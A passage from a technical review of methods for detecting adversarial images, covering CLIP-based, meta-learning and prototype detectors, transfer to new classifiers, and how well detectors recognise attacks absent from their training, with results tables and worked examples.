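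PGD at this budget resembles noise so closely that a simple formula catches most of it, so high scores against PGD are weak evidence that an encoder has learned anything subtle. This applies to SimCat too. Its best results are against PGD with the same ℓ∞ budget, and Moayeri and Feizi did not compare it with a noise estimate. CLIP's advantage is clearer on the other three attacks. Krakover and colleagues found that Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool changes tend to follow the edges of objects, which may be why they are harder to detect.

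Their detector also depends more on attacked examples than the 200 clean pictures suggest. They chose the ten descriptions by how well these worked on a validation set, and the validation set they used to choose the scoring rule contained attacked pictures. The choice of descriptions matters, since the obvious one, "A noisy image", barely separated attacked pictures from clean ones.

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) also keeps CLIP frozen. Its detector compares each picture with a fixed set of general descriptions, reduces the responses to 43 measurements and passes these to a small trained network. On attacks seen in training, the AUC was between 91.0% and almost 100%. But the detector trained on 70% of each dataset, and the attacks targeted the same CLIP model that it uses. Such an attack has to shift CLIP's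 embedding to succeed, whereas an attack on another classifier might leave that embedding almost unchanged.

They also tested a much simpler detector, which uses only how confident CLIP is in its classification. Its AUC against PGD on the STL-10 pictures was 67.4% with one version of CLIP, compared with 98.0% for the full method. On Tiny-ImageNet, the simple detector did slightly better than the full method, with 99.4% compared to 98.2%. The benefit of a more elaborate detector can therefore depend as much on the pictures as on the encoder.

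Encoders trained on pictures alone, without labels or captions, have also improved. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) compares one of these, DINOv2, with four other encoders on 15 pairs of clean and adversarial pictures. DINOv2's embeddings moved the most, by an average cosine distance of 0.13 to 0.18 per picture, while those of a small CLIP model moved by about 0.05. One reason is that DINOv2 represents a picture on a 37-by-37 grid, while that CLIP model uses a 7-by-7 grid. For all five encoders, though, the parts of the grid that changed differed from picture to picture, with almost no correlation between them. A more sensitive encoder therefore does not necessarily give a detector a more consistent pattern to learn, although the embeddings could still move in a consistent direction even when different parts of each picture change.

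*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the detection of AI-generated pictures, where results now favour DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 over encoders trained with captions. But studies that freeze the encoder and studies that adapt a small part of it have reached opposite conclusions about how much to change it. SimCat's two baselines raise the same question for adversarial examples. Answering it would require giving the same five examples to detectors that differ only in their encoder, which none of these newer studies does.

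## Can training on known attacks prepare a detector to learn a new one?

SimCat's encoder is not exposed to any attacks before the defender supplies the five examples. But defenders usually have plenty of examples of older attacks, since public software libraries can generate them, and they could use these to train a detector that quickly learns to detect new attacks. This seems to work, although the published gains depend heavily on the network's design, and the best results depend on an assumption about how many of the incoming pictures are attacked.

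### Learning from thousands of small tasks

Researchers call this approach meta-learning. They divide the training data into many small tasks that imitate the situation the detector will later face. Each task contains clean pictures and pictures altered by one attack. The detector learns the task from a handful of labelled examples, called the support set, and researchers then test it on other pictures of the same two kinds, called the query set. During training, they know the labels of the query pictures and use the detector's errors on them to improve it. In use, the support set comes from the new attack, and the query set contains the pictures the detector has to judge.

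Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *MetaAdvDet*, applied this to attack detection, as far as they knew for the first time. Their detector is a small network with three convolutional layers. They train it by a form of MAML, the method introduced in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), which looks for starting parameters from which a few ordinary training steps go a long way. With θ for the parameters of a master network, training repeats these steps:

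1. Copy θ into a working network, whose parameters are θ′.
2. Update the copy 12 times on the support set of one task: θ′ ← θ′ − 0.001 · ∇L_support(θ′). These are the inner updates.
3. Compute the copy's loss on the query set (35 clean and 35 attacked pictures), and the gradient of that loss with respect to the original θ.
4. After 30 tasks, add up their gradients and change the master network: θ ← θ − 0.0001 · Σ ∇L_query(θ′). This is the outer update.

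Step 3 differs from ordinary training because it computes the loss on the updated copy but takes the gradient with respect to the starting point. Suppose a network has a single parameter θ and there are two tasks, with losses θ² and 4(θ − 10)². Ordinary training on both would settle at θ = 8, where the total loss is 80. If the network may take one gradient step of size 0.1 on each task before the loss is measured, the best starting point is θ = 2. The total loss there is 260, but after the step it falls to 12.8, compared with 41.6 for a network that started at 8. One step corrects most of the error on the second task because its loss is steeper, so the starting point can favour the first task, which is slower to learn.

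When a new attack appears, the defender copies the master network and updates the copy 20 times on one or five examples of each kind.

### Keeping the test attacks out of training

To test this, Ma and colleagues built the cross-adversary benchmark, in which no attack appears in both training and testing. They ran every attack against a small four-layer classifier and kept the images it misclassified.

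| Use | Attacks |
|---|---|
| Training | fast gradient sign method, BIM, MI-FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, JSMA, SPSA, VAT, MaxConfidence |
| Validation | L-BFGS |
| Testing | EAD, DeepFool, NewtonFool, spatial transformation, semantic attack |

The division between training and test attacks was meant to keep similar attacks on the same side. BIM and MI-FGSM are grouped with the fast gradient sign method because they are repeated versions of it. The separation is incomplete, though, because EAD and the Carlini-Wagner attack are on opposite sides, and EAD is a Carlini-Wagner attack with an added penalty on the sum of the absolute changes. The spatial transformation, which moves pixels, and the semantic attack, which turns a picture into its negative, resemble the training attacks much less.

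The test has 1,000 tasks, each with 15 clean and 15 attacked query pictures, and the table gives the average F1 score in per cent. The ordinary network has the same three layers as MetaAdvDet but was trained on a balanced mixture of the known attacks and clean pictures, without dividing them into tasks. NeuralFP and TransformDet are earlier detectors. All the detectors adjusted to the same support sets.

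| | CIFAR-10, 1-shot | 5-shot | Fashion-MNIST, 1-shot | 5-shot | MNIST, 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 53.6 | 64.3 | 74.4 | 85.0 | 79.7 | 80.8 |
| NeuralFP | 69.8 | 70.0 | 79.8 | 81.7 | 78.0 | 90.6 |
| TransformDet | 66.2 | 69.7 | 71.2 | 87.9 | 84.0 | 90.4 |
| MetaAdvDet | 68.5 | 79.1 | 84.8 | 94.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 |

MetaAdvDet clearly outperforms the ordinary network in every comparison, so dividing the training into tasks helped. Alterations are easier to detect in MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), which contain greyscale images on plain backgrounds. CIFAR-10 is the harder test, and its 1-shot scores need closer examination.

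### How good is an F1 of 68.5?

Ma and colleagues count clean pictures as the positive class. A true positive is therefore a clean picture that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an attacked picture that it accepts. A rule that calls every picture clean gets all 15 clean pictures right and all 15 attacked ones wrong, so

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN) = 30 / (30 + 15 + 0) ≈ 66.7%

This useless rule comes within two points of MetaAdvDet's 1-shot score on CIFAR-10 and beats TransformDet's. NeuralFP's scores of about 70% are hardly better evidence, because its evaluation used the best threshold for each task. One available threshold accepts every picture, which guarantees a score of at least 66.7%.

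Different mixtures of errors can produce the same F1, so a detector that scores near 66.7% may still have learned something. On a balanced test, an F1 of 68.5% could mean an accuracy anywhere from about 54%, if the detector accepts every clean picture and nearly every attacked one, to 76%, if it accepts no attacked pictures but rejects almost half the clean ones. The paper doesn't report the accuracy, which would show where in this range the detector falls. The 5-shot score of 79.1% is far enough above the trivial rule's score to be convincing evidence that the detector learned something.

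The averages also hide large differences between attacks. With one example, MetaAdvDet scored 81.1% on the spatial transformation and 76.3% on the semantic attack, but 64.7% on NewtonFool. If the five test attacks had equal shares of the tasks, the scores on EAD and DeepFool must have averaged about 60%. So the detector did best on the attacks least like its training attacks, presumably because these change the picture most visibly. With five examples, its score rose to 73.5% on NewtonFool and 92.0% on the spatial transformation.

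Another of their experiments hints at how much the detector learns from its single example. They normally gave clean pictures the same label in every task, but in this one they swapped the two labels at random from task to task, so the network could find out which label meant "clean" only from the support set. This reduced the 1-shot score from 68.6% to 61.6%, but the 5-shot score only from 78.7% to 77.2%. With fixed labels, part of the 1-shot performance probably comes from a general idea of what attacked pictures look like, which the network formed during training, and little from the new example.

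### Prototypes in place of fine-tuning

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Generalization in Few-Shot Learning for Detecting Unknown Adversarial Examples*, keep the tasks but drop the inner updates. Their detector, PAD, follows *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017). It embeds the support pictures with a ten-layer residual network and averages the embeddings of each class. These averages are the prototypes, and a query picture belongs to the class whose prototype is nearer. With d for the squared Euclidean distance to a prototype, the probability that a picture is attacked is

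p(attacked) = exp(−d_attacked) / [ exp(−d_attacked) + exp(−d_clean) ]

Training adjusts the network to assign high probabilities to the correct classes of query pictures from the known attacks. To learn a new attack, the detector only has to compute two averages.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the detector has two clean examples and two attacked ones. The clean examples are at (0, 1) and (2, 1), so their prototype is (1, 1). The attacked examples are at (2, 3) and (4, 3), so their prototype is (3, 3). A query picture at (2, 1.5) has a squared distance of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25 from the clean prototype and 1² + 1.5² = 3.25 from the attacked one. The difference is 2, so the probability of an attack is 1 / (1 + e²), or about 12%, and the detector accepts the picture.

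An average of one or five embeddings is a rough estimate of where a class lies. To improve the estimate, PAD also uses the unlabelled query pictures, which it processes together in two further stages.

It first normalises the embeddings by subtracting the support set's average from each support embedding and the query set's average from each query embedding, then scaling each result to length one. If half of each set is attacked, this places the clean pictures on one side of zero and the attacked ones on the other. If all the query pictures were clean, subtracting their average would scatter them around zero.

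The second stage comes from *Leveraging the Feature Distribution in Transfer-based Few-Shot Learning* (Hu, Gripon and Pateux, 2020). It divides each picture's weight between the two classes to minimise the total of weight times squared distance, with an entropy term that keeps the division soft. Each picture's weights have a fixed sum, and each class must receive exactly half of the batch's total weight. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the solution by alternately rescaling the rows and columns of the table of weights until both conditions hold.

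With only two classes, this amounts to moving the threshold until half the batch is classified as attacked. The table shows the effect on four query pictures in the example above. It omits the normalisation and weights distance and entropy equally.

| Query picture | d_clean | d_attacked | Attacked, judged alone | Attacked, judged as a batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1) | 0.25 | 10.25 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
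| (1, 1.5) | 0.25 | 6.25 | 0.2% | 11.9% |
| (2, 1.5) | 1.25 | 3.25 | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| (2, 2.5) | 3.25 | 1.25 | 88.1% | 99.8% |

Only the last picture is classified as attacked when each is judged alone, but the last two are when the pictures are judged as a batch, because the probabilities in the final column have to add up to two. PAD then recomputes each prototype from the support pictures and the weighted query pictures, and moves the old prototype a fifth of the way towards the new one. In the example, the attacked prototype shifts from (3, 3) to about (2.89, 2.90). After 20 rounds, PAD gives each picture the label with the larger weight.

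This can correct a badly placed prototype if half the batch really is attacked, but if all four pictures were clean, the detector would still reject two of them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that unbalanced batches may hurt performance. Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022) found in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* that Hu and colleagues' method lost about 17 to 20 points of accuracy in ordinary object recognition when class sizes varied.

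### Where does PAD's advantage come from?

Liu and colleagues rebuilt the cross-adversary benchmark and reran MetaAdvDet on it. They also added ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with full-size pictures. The table shows F1 scores in per cent, again with clean pictures as the positive class.

| | CIFAR-10, 1-shot | 5-shot | ImageNette, 1-shot | 5-shot | MNIST, 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
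| Ordinary training, PAD's network | 50.0 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 61.3 | 97.9 | 98.6 |
| MetaAdvDet | 60.5 | 72.2 | 57.2 | 76.8 | 92.9 | 98.1 |
| PACA | 74.1 | 79.0 | 66.8 | 76.0 | 98.3 | 99.3 |
| PAD, each picture judged alone | 80.8 | 87.4 | 71.6 | 85.3 | – | – |
| PAD | 85.3 | 88.9 | 79.1 | 88.4 | 99.6 | 99.9 |

On CIFAR-10, MetaAdvDet scored seven to eight points lower on the new benchmark than in its own paper. The benchmark used a newly trained classifier and newly generated attacks, and a difference this large suggests that gaps of a few points are not a reliable way to rank detectors from different papers. MetaAdvDet's 1-shot score of 60.5% is lower than the score from labelling everything clean, but its accuracy was 60.3%, compared with 50% for that rule, so it had learned something. PAD outperforms MetaAdvDet on either set of figures, with CIFAR-10 accuracy of 85.2% with one example and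 88.9% with five.

Most of that lead remains without the assumption about the batch. Judging pictures one at a time lowers PAD's score by 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 on ImageNette in the 1-shot tests, but by only 1.5 and 3.1 points in the 5-shot tests. One would expect this smaller drop if the batch mainly makes up for poorly estimated prototypes. The scores without the batch are the relevant ones for a system that receives pictures one at a time.

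The first layer of the network mattered more. PAD begins with a single layer of 7-by-7 filters and, unlike standard residual networks, has no pooling after it. Pooling merges neighbouring values and can erase faint, noise-like changes. When Liu and colleagues replaced the large filters with three layers of 3-by-3 filters, still without pooling and judging each picture alone, the CIFAR-10 scores fell from 80.8% to 53.1% and from 87.4% to 64.5%. The same change lowered ImageNette scores by only about four points. At least on small pictures, then, much of PAD's advantage over MetaAdvDet may come from its architecture rather than its prototypes.

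The top row of the table is meant to isolate the effect of training on tasks. It uses PAD's network, trained in the ordinary way on the same known attacks and then frozen, with a new final layer for each support set. On CIFAR-10 it barely beats guessing, but the final layer received only 20 updates, which may have been too few. PACA's results also raise some doubt about the need for meta-learning. PACA combines traces in the pixels with the protected classifier's confidence, and it beat MetaAdvDet in five of the six tests without any training on tasks.

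PAD improved detection of unfamiliar attacks but was weaker on more familiar ones. On CIFAR-10, it did worse than MetaAdvDet and PACA against AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and against a combination of ℓ∞ attacks. Both resemble the ℓ∞ attacks that dominate the training set, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the other detectors had overfitted to this kind of attack. They also point out that each of their tasks contains only one attack, and that mixing several could spoil the class averages.

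### A large stock of old attacks

"One-shot" describes only the last stage of these methods. For CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues had about 404,000 successful adversarial examples from the nine training attacks, which they arranged into 20,000 tasks. Generating such a large collection can be slow. Liu and colleagues needed 15.5 hours on one graphics processor to generate the JSMA images for CIFAR-10 and 32.2 hours for ImageNette. Moayeri and Feizi needed no such collection for SimCat.

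It is unclear which approach detects new attacks better. Moayeri and Feizi report 68.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 88.4% for PAD, but their figure is for one detector covering eight attacks at once, while PAD gets a fresh support set for each attack. Liu and colleagues did not include SimCat in their comparison. In object recognition, Veilleux and colleagues report that a conventionally trained network with a simple classifier on top usually does better than meta-learning. On a standard 5-shot test with five classes, a prototypical network was 74.2% accurate, while the simplest conventional method, using the same type of network, was 78.9% accurate. Whether this holds for attacks depends on how much of an attack's trace an encoder trained on objects preserves.

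Theory gives some idea of which attacks the training set must contain. *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2020) proves a guarantee for new tasks that are mixtures of the training tasks. The loss on a mixture is the same mixture of the training losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. If the training tasks included PGD and JSMA, this would cover a new attacker who uses each half the time, but not one who rotates images. *Generalization of Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2021) bounds the additional error on any new task using the total variation distance between the new task and the training tasks. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For an attack that leaves a new kind of trace, the distance would be close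 to 1 and the bound would guarantee very little. MetaAdvDet's good results on spatial transformations show that a detector can succeed without such a guarantee.

Recent papers have varied the design of the tasks. In *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (2025), on radio signal classifiers, each task pairs an attack method with a different substitute model, so training also covers variation in the attacked network. *A Multi-directional Meta-Learning Framework for Class-Generalizable Anomaly Detection* (2026) addresses intrusion detection in computer networks. Its inner updates use only normal traffic, and its outer update adds 5 to 50 samples of each known attack. This may suit defenders better because normal data are plentiful.

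### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector's training also becomes partly less useful when the protected classifier changes. MetaAdvDet is fairly robust to this change because its only input is the image. When Ma and colleagues trained it on all attack types against one classifier and tested it on attacks against another, its 1-shot F1 on CIFAR-10 was 83.2% to 85.4%, well above the 68.5% for new attacks. Many other detectors use the classifier's internal activations, which change completely with a new network.

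Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, try to save such a detector. Theirs takes activations from four stages of the classifier, reduces each to a list of 128 numbers, and uses a small graph network to judge how the four lists relate to one another. For a new classifier, they freeze the graph network and train only the layers that produce the lists, together with a small correction:

corrected list = new list + 0.1 · tanh( R(new list, old list) )

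R is a small network. The old list comes from running the same picture through the old classifier, so the system has to keep running both classifiers, which adds to the computation needed for every decision. The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so no entry can change by more than 0.1.

They compared this with training the same kind of detector from scratch on the new classifier, using attacks that also tried to evade the detector. The table shows the AUC in per cent, averaged over three changes of classifier and four attacks.

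| Share of training data | CIFAR-10, transferred | retrained | STL-10, transferred | retrained | SVHN, transferred | retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82.6 | 86.7 | 56.4 | 72.7 | 90.3 | 77.1 |
| 5% | 93.3 | 91.0 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 94.4 | 83.8 |
| 100% | 93.2 | 88.8 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 95.4 | 82.1 |

With 5% of the data or more, transfer beat retraining on average. At 1%, where it should help most, it lost on two of the three datasets, averaging 76.4% against 78.9% for retraining. Vashagh and Razavi-Far think that so few examples may not be enough to fit the new layers and corrections. The short training may be an equally important cause. With 1% of STL-10, about 91 clean pictures, all the data fits into one batch, so five passes give roughly five updates. On SVHN, where transfer won easily, the detectors had 30 passes through a larger set. Even the smallest CIFAR-10 set had about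 420 clean pictures and an attacked version of each, so the experiment doesn't show how well transfer would work with only five pictures.

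## How well do detectors recognise attacks absent from their training?

MetaAdvDet and PAD adapt to a new attack using one to five examples of it. But the first images from a new attack usually arrive unlabelled and mixed in with ordinary ones. The detectors in this section get no examples of the attack they are tested on, and all the attacks are oblivious.

An attack can be new to a detector in at least three ways. It may be a variant of a known attack, such as BIM when the detector was trained on PGD. It may belong to a different family, such as a recolouring attack when the training set contained only noise-like changes. Or it may use a known procedure with a different distance measure or budget, such as PGD with an ℓ2 limit instead of an ℓ∞ limit. Researchers call all of these "unseen", so a score on unseen attacks is hard to interpret unless you know which kind the test contained.

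### SimCat with one attack left out

Moayeri and Feizi used the eight ImageNet attacks to test SimCat on unseen attacks. They trained detectors on 100 examples of a single attack and tested them on the other seven. They also trained detectors on seven attacks and tested them on the eighth. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Only this attack in training, tested on the other seven | This attack left out, 5 examples of each other attack | This attack left out, 20 examples of each |
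|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-ℓ2 | 68.8 | 66.4 | 71.1 |
| PGD-ℓ∞ | 67.9 | 70.7 | 76.6 |
| PPGD | 68.5 | 65.6 | 69.0 |
| LPA | 69.2 | 73.4 | 80.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 62.2 | 51.5 | 51.1 |
| ReColorAdv | 64.9 | 71.4 | 74.6 |
| StAdv | 65.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| JPEG | 50.2 | 69.9 | 79.4 |
| Average | 64.7 | 66.5 | 71.1 |

With five examples of each attack, SimCat's average on left-out attacks was two points below the 68.5% it scored when its training set included all eight attacks. Its accuracy therefore falls little when an attack is new, but it had little room to fall, since SimCat misclassified almost a third of the pictures even after training on all eight attacks.

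Moayeri and Feizi conclude that PPGD and LPA, the two attacks limited by the perceptual distance LPIPS, are the best to train on. The averages barely support this, since PGD-ℓ2 ranks between them and PGD-ℓ∞ is less than a point behind PPGD.

A detector trained only on JPEG attacks did no better than guessing on the other seven attacks, yet detectors trained on those seven recognised JPEG attacks well. A linear rule can produce this asymmetry if JPEG attacks leave both the usual trace and a stronger one of their own. For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers, with clean pictures at (0, 0). Most attacks move a picture to (2, 0), but JPEG attacks move it to (2, 6).

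| Training attack | Weights | Threshold, halfway | Score of a JPEG picture | Score of another attacked picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | (2, 6) | 20 | 40 | 4 |
| Another attack | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The rule trained on JPEG relies mostly on the second number, so it classifies the other attacked pictures as clean. The rule trained on another attack uses only the first number and detects both kinds of attack. Moayeri and Feizi did not test this explanation, but it fits their figures, because a detector that classifies every picture as clean is right about half the time.

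### Why did Carlini-Wagner attacks stay at chance?

Four times as much training data raised SimCat's accuracy on the other left-out attacks by 2.8 to 9.5 points, but did not raise it on the Carlini-Wagner attack. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, count attacks of this type among the hardest to detect, which is plausible because the method looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. But Moayeri and Feizi's Carlini-Wagner images were also made differently from the others.

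One difference is that the Carlini-Wagner pictures came from 200 photographs that the other attacks did not use. If these photographs scored unusually high or low, the clean and attacked versions would both fall on the same side of the threshold, and accuracy would be about 50% even if the attack had raised every score. The AUC would show this, but the paper gives only accuracy. However, the detector trained on Carlini-Wagner pictures alone was 62.2% accurate on the other attacks, which counts against this explanation because the detector had learned something that carried over to different photographs.

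Moayeri and Feizi also fixed the weight c at 0.25 instead of searching for the smallest value that works. A fixed value may be too low for some pictures, so that the attack changes them very little and fails. They do not report how many of the 200 attacks succeeded. Any that failed would have left practically clean pictures labelled as attacked.

The Carlini-Wagner attack may also leave the same kind of trace as the others, only fainter. Suppose most attacks raise a picture's score by 4 and Carlini-Wagner raises it by 1. A detector trained on the stronger attacks would set its threshold near 2 and miss most Carlini-Wagner pictures. One trained on Carlini-Wagner would set it near 0.5 and catch the stronger attacks, though with more false alarms because clean pictures' scores vary. This would explain both the 51% and the 62%. It would also explain why extra data didn't help, since more examples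 of strong attacks would not lower the threshold. Running the attack on the same photographs as the others, with c chosen for each picture, would help settle the question.

### Reading the picture or reading the classifier

To measure how much worse a detector performs when an attack is new, one has to test it on the same attack with and without training on that attack. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (Karkar, Gallinari and Rakotomamonjy, 2023) makes this comparison for two detectors. An older one measures how far a picture departs from the statistical regularities of natural photographs. The paper's own detector examines the layers of the protected classifier instead of the picture.

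That classifier is a residual network, which transforms its input in many small steps, xₘ₊₁ = xₘ + rₘ(xₘ). For each step, the detector records the average squared size of rₘ and the cosine between rₘ and a fixed vector. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then uses these values to label the input clean or attacked. An adversarial example starts close to pictures of its true class and ends up among pictures of another class, so Karkar and colleagues expect it to move differently from clean pictures at some step.

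The table shows detection accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent. Each detector trained on about 9,000 clean pictures and an attacked version of each, far more than in few-shot training. "FGSM" stands for fast gradient sign method.

| Test attack | Classifier layers, trained on this attack | Classifier layers, trained on FGSM | Image statistics, trained on this attack | Image statistics, trained on FGSM |
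|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 97.5 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 93.9 |
| Auto-PGD | 94.1 | 89.3 | 94.3 | 92.1 |
| AutoAttack | 88.9 | 85.1 | 88.8 | 51.8 |
| DeepFool | 100.0 | 91.0 | 99.8 | 51.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.0 | 93.2 | 93.9 | 50.8 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.9 | 93.0 | 99.7 | 52.1 |
| Boundary attack | 96.6 | 90.9 | 92.1 | 59.9 |

After training on FGSM, the image-statistics detector still recognised BIM and Auto-PGD, which are variants of FGSM, but was close to guessing on almost every other attack. Carlini-Wagner attacks do leave a detectable trace in the image, since the same detector was 93.9% accurate when its training included examples of them, but the FGSM-trained version had learned to rely on different features. Accuracy also fell to 51.8% on AutoAttack, even though it had the same ℓ∞ budget as the training attack (0.03 on a 0–1 scale).

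The detector that reads the classifier's layers lost only about five points on average. This makes sense because attackers must change the classifier's decision to succeed, however they alter the picture, and that change must show somewhere in its layers. They don't have to change SimCat's encoder in any particular way, because it is a separate network. But reading the classifier only partly solves the problem. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the same detector's accuracy on Carlini-Wagner fell from 97.0% to 78.2% when it was trained only on FGSM.

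Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, use the classifier's training pictures as well. For an input z′ and a training picture z, they compute the influence

I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where the gradients are taken with respect to the classifier's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. The influence estimates how the loss on z′ would change if z counted slightly more in training. They find the training pictures that most support the classifier's decision and those that most oppose it. They then check how close these are to the input in the classifier's embedding space, and how they rank among its neighbours. For a clean picture, the supporting pictures are usually among the nearest neighbours, but for an adversarial example they often are not. Logistic regression turns these distances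 and ranks into a verdict.

The next table gives the AUC, in per cent, for detectors trained only on FGSM. JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels. The ℓ1 distance listed for EAD is the sum of the absolute changes.

| | FGSM (in training) | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | JSMA | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ2 | ℓ0 | ℓ1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.8 | 93.9 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
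| CIFAR-100 | 87.2 | 81.9 | 78.8 | 93.2 | 80.8 | 70.5 |
| SVHN | 91.1 | 89.8 | 95.8 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 92.0 |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the detector did better on four of the five new attacks than on the attack it was trained on. How visible an attack is to a given detector can evidently matter more than whether it was in the training data. Similarity to FGSM is again a poor guide to how easily an attack is detected, because Carlini-Wagner was easier to detect than PGD on all three datasets, even though PGD is the attack in the table most similar to FGSM. Carlini-Wagner was also far easier to detect for this detector than for SimCat, which supports the idea that the attack is more visible in the classifier's own layers.

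These results come from the last layer before classification. When Cohen and colleagues used all the layers, the CIFAR-10 detector's AUC on FGSM itself rose to almost 100%, but detection of new attacks became weaker. Karkar and colleagues' training method, which makes the classifier's layers behave more regularly on clean pictures, generally improved detection of known attacks, but helped less with unseen ones and sometimes made detection worse. A defender who chooses between detectors by their scores on known attacks may therefore choose one that is worse at detecting new attacks.

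The amount of computation that influence functions require is another obstacle. The method has to compute the influence of every training picture on each incoming picture, and Cohen and colleagues used only 10,000 of their 49,000 training pictures at test time to reduce this work.

### Near-perfect scores on related attacks

Some newer detectors have much higher reported scores, but mostly on attacks that resemble those in their training sets. Zhang and colleagues' adapted CLIP detector scored almost 100% on known attacks on face photographs. They also trained it on one attack at a time and tested it on all eight. When trained on FGSM, it was at least 99.5% accurate on five of the other attacks and 98.4% accurate on a sixth, TI-FGSM. These six attacks are all variants of FGSM that build on its gradient sign step.

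The exception is TIPIM, a method for disguising a person's identity in photographs, on which the same detector had an accuracy of 94.5%. That is only slightly above the 93% or so that labelling every picture as attacked would score, since the published accuracies and F1 scores imply that about 7% of the test pictures were clean. But labelling everything as attacked would give a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for clean and attacked pictures) of only about 48%, and the detector's was 84.4%. Its accuracy and macro-F1 are consistent with missing about 6% of the TIPIM pictures and raising hardly any false alarms. In a second series of tests, with the budget doubled from 5/255 to 10/255, its accuracy on TIPIM was 99.7%.

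*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) tests a bigger change, from white-box to black-box attacks and the reverse. Its detector builds a graph of which parts of the classifier respond to an input and how strongly they are connected, then classifies the graph with a neural network. Trained on three white-box attacks, it was 98.3% accurate on each of three black-box attacks. With the training and test attacks swapped, its accuracy ranged from 96.7% to 100%.

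But "white-box" and "black-box" describe what the attacker knows, and both kinds of attack can change a picture in very similar ways. All six attacks used an ℓ∞ limit, with a budget as high as 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, which is almost ten times the common 8/255 and makes the changes easy to see. Each test also seems to have used only 30 clean and 30 attacked pictures, since every accuracy is a multiple of one sixtieth. A detector that catches all 30 attacked pictures could still miss up to about 10% of them in the long run. Ben Hmida and Khan warn that another of their experiments, in which one detector trained on all six attacks, gives no evidence about unseen ones.

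*AED-PADA* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a detector on images from ten older attacks and tests it on seven newer ones, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. Many of the newer attacks extend the older ones. Auto-PGD, for example, is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and three others refine FGSM. When the protected classifier was a ResNet-18, the detector's average accuracy on the seven newer attacks was 94.7% on CIFAR-10, 94.3% on SVHN and 99.7% on ImageNet.

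These averages include some much lower scores. On SVHN, accuracy on Auto-PGD was only 74.5%, even though it closely resembles PGD, one of the ten older attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector scored 84.3% on SSA, an attack that varies the picture's frequencies during its search, and only 65.8% when the protected classifier was a VGG-16, an older type of network.

Peng and colleagues also trained detectors at a budget of 2/255 and tested them at other budgets. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on the same seven attacks. The steganalysis detector is an older method based on techniques for finding messages hidden in pictures.

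| Test budget | AED-PADA, CIFAR-10 | Steganalysis, CIFAR-10 | AED-PADA, SVHN | Steganalysis, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 89.9 | 67.8 | 89.1 | 58.3 |
| 2/255 (as in training) | 94.7 | 85.2 | 93.3 | 81.0 |
| 4/255 | 97.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 94.7 |
| 8/255 | 95.2 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 95.4 |

Both detectors handled larger changes well, but halving the budget lowered their scores. This matches the suggestion that SimCat missed Carlini-Wagner attacks because it had trained on stronger ones. A defender who can choose the training budget should probably choose a small one.

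### Variety or quantity?

A defender who can easily generate training attacks can add more pictures from one attack or pictures from more attacks. Moayeri and Feizi point out that SimCat averaged 1.8 points higher on unseen attacks when trained on 35 attacked pictures, five from each of seven attacks, than when trained on 100 pictures from one attack. The detector trained on the JPEG attack accounts for the whole difference. Without that detector, the single-attack average rises from 64.7% to 66.7%, slightly above the 66.5% for the mixture. With this few pictures, training on several attacks mainly protects against choosing a single attack that generalises poorly.

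The mixture's average rose to 71.1% with 140 attacked pictures, more than six points above the single-attack detectors. The 40 extra pictures seem too few to explain that lead, since doubling the data had added only two to three points in SimCat's other ImageNet tests. Training on a mixture of attacks therefore probably helps once there are enough examples of each.

Peng and colleagues made a more direct comparison, training each time on the same number of pictures from three attacks. Their method first trains a network to tell the ten older attacks apart, then groups attacks whose pictures have similar embeddings. It chooses one attack from each group so that the chosen attacks together cover as much of the embedding space as possible. It then trains the detector on the chosen attacks while aligning their features with those of a mixture of all ten. The table shows average accuracy on the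 seven new attacks for some of the combinations, using CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18.

| Training attacks | Groups | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DIM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner | different | 94.7 |
| FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner | different | 94.6 |
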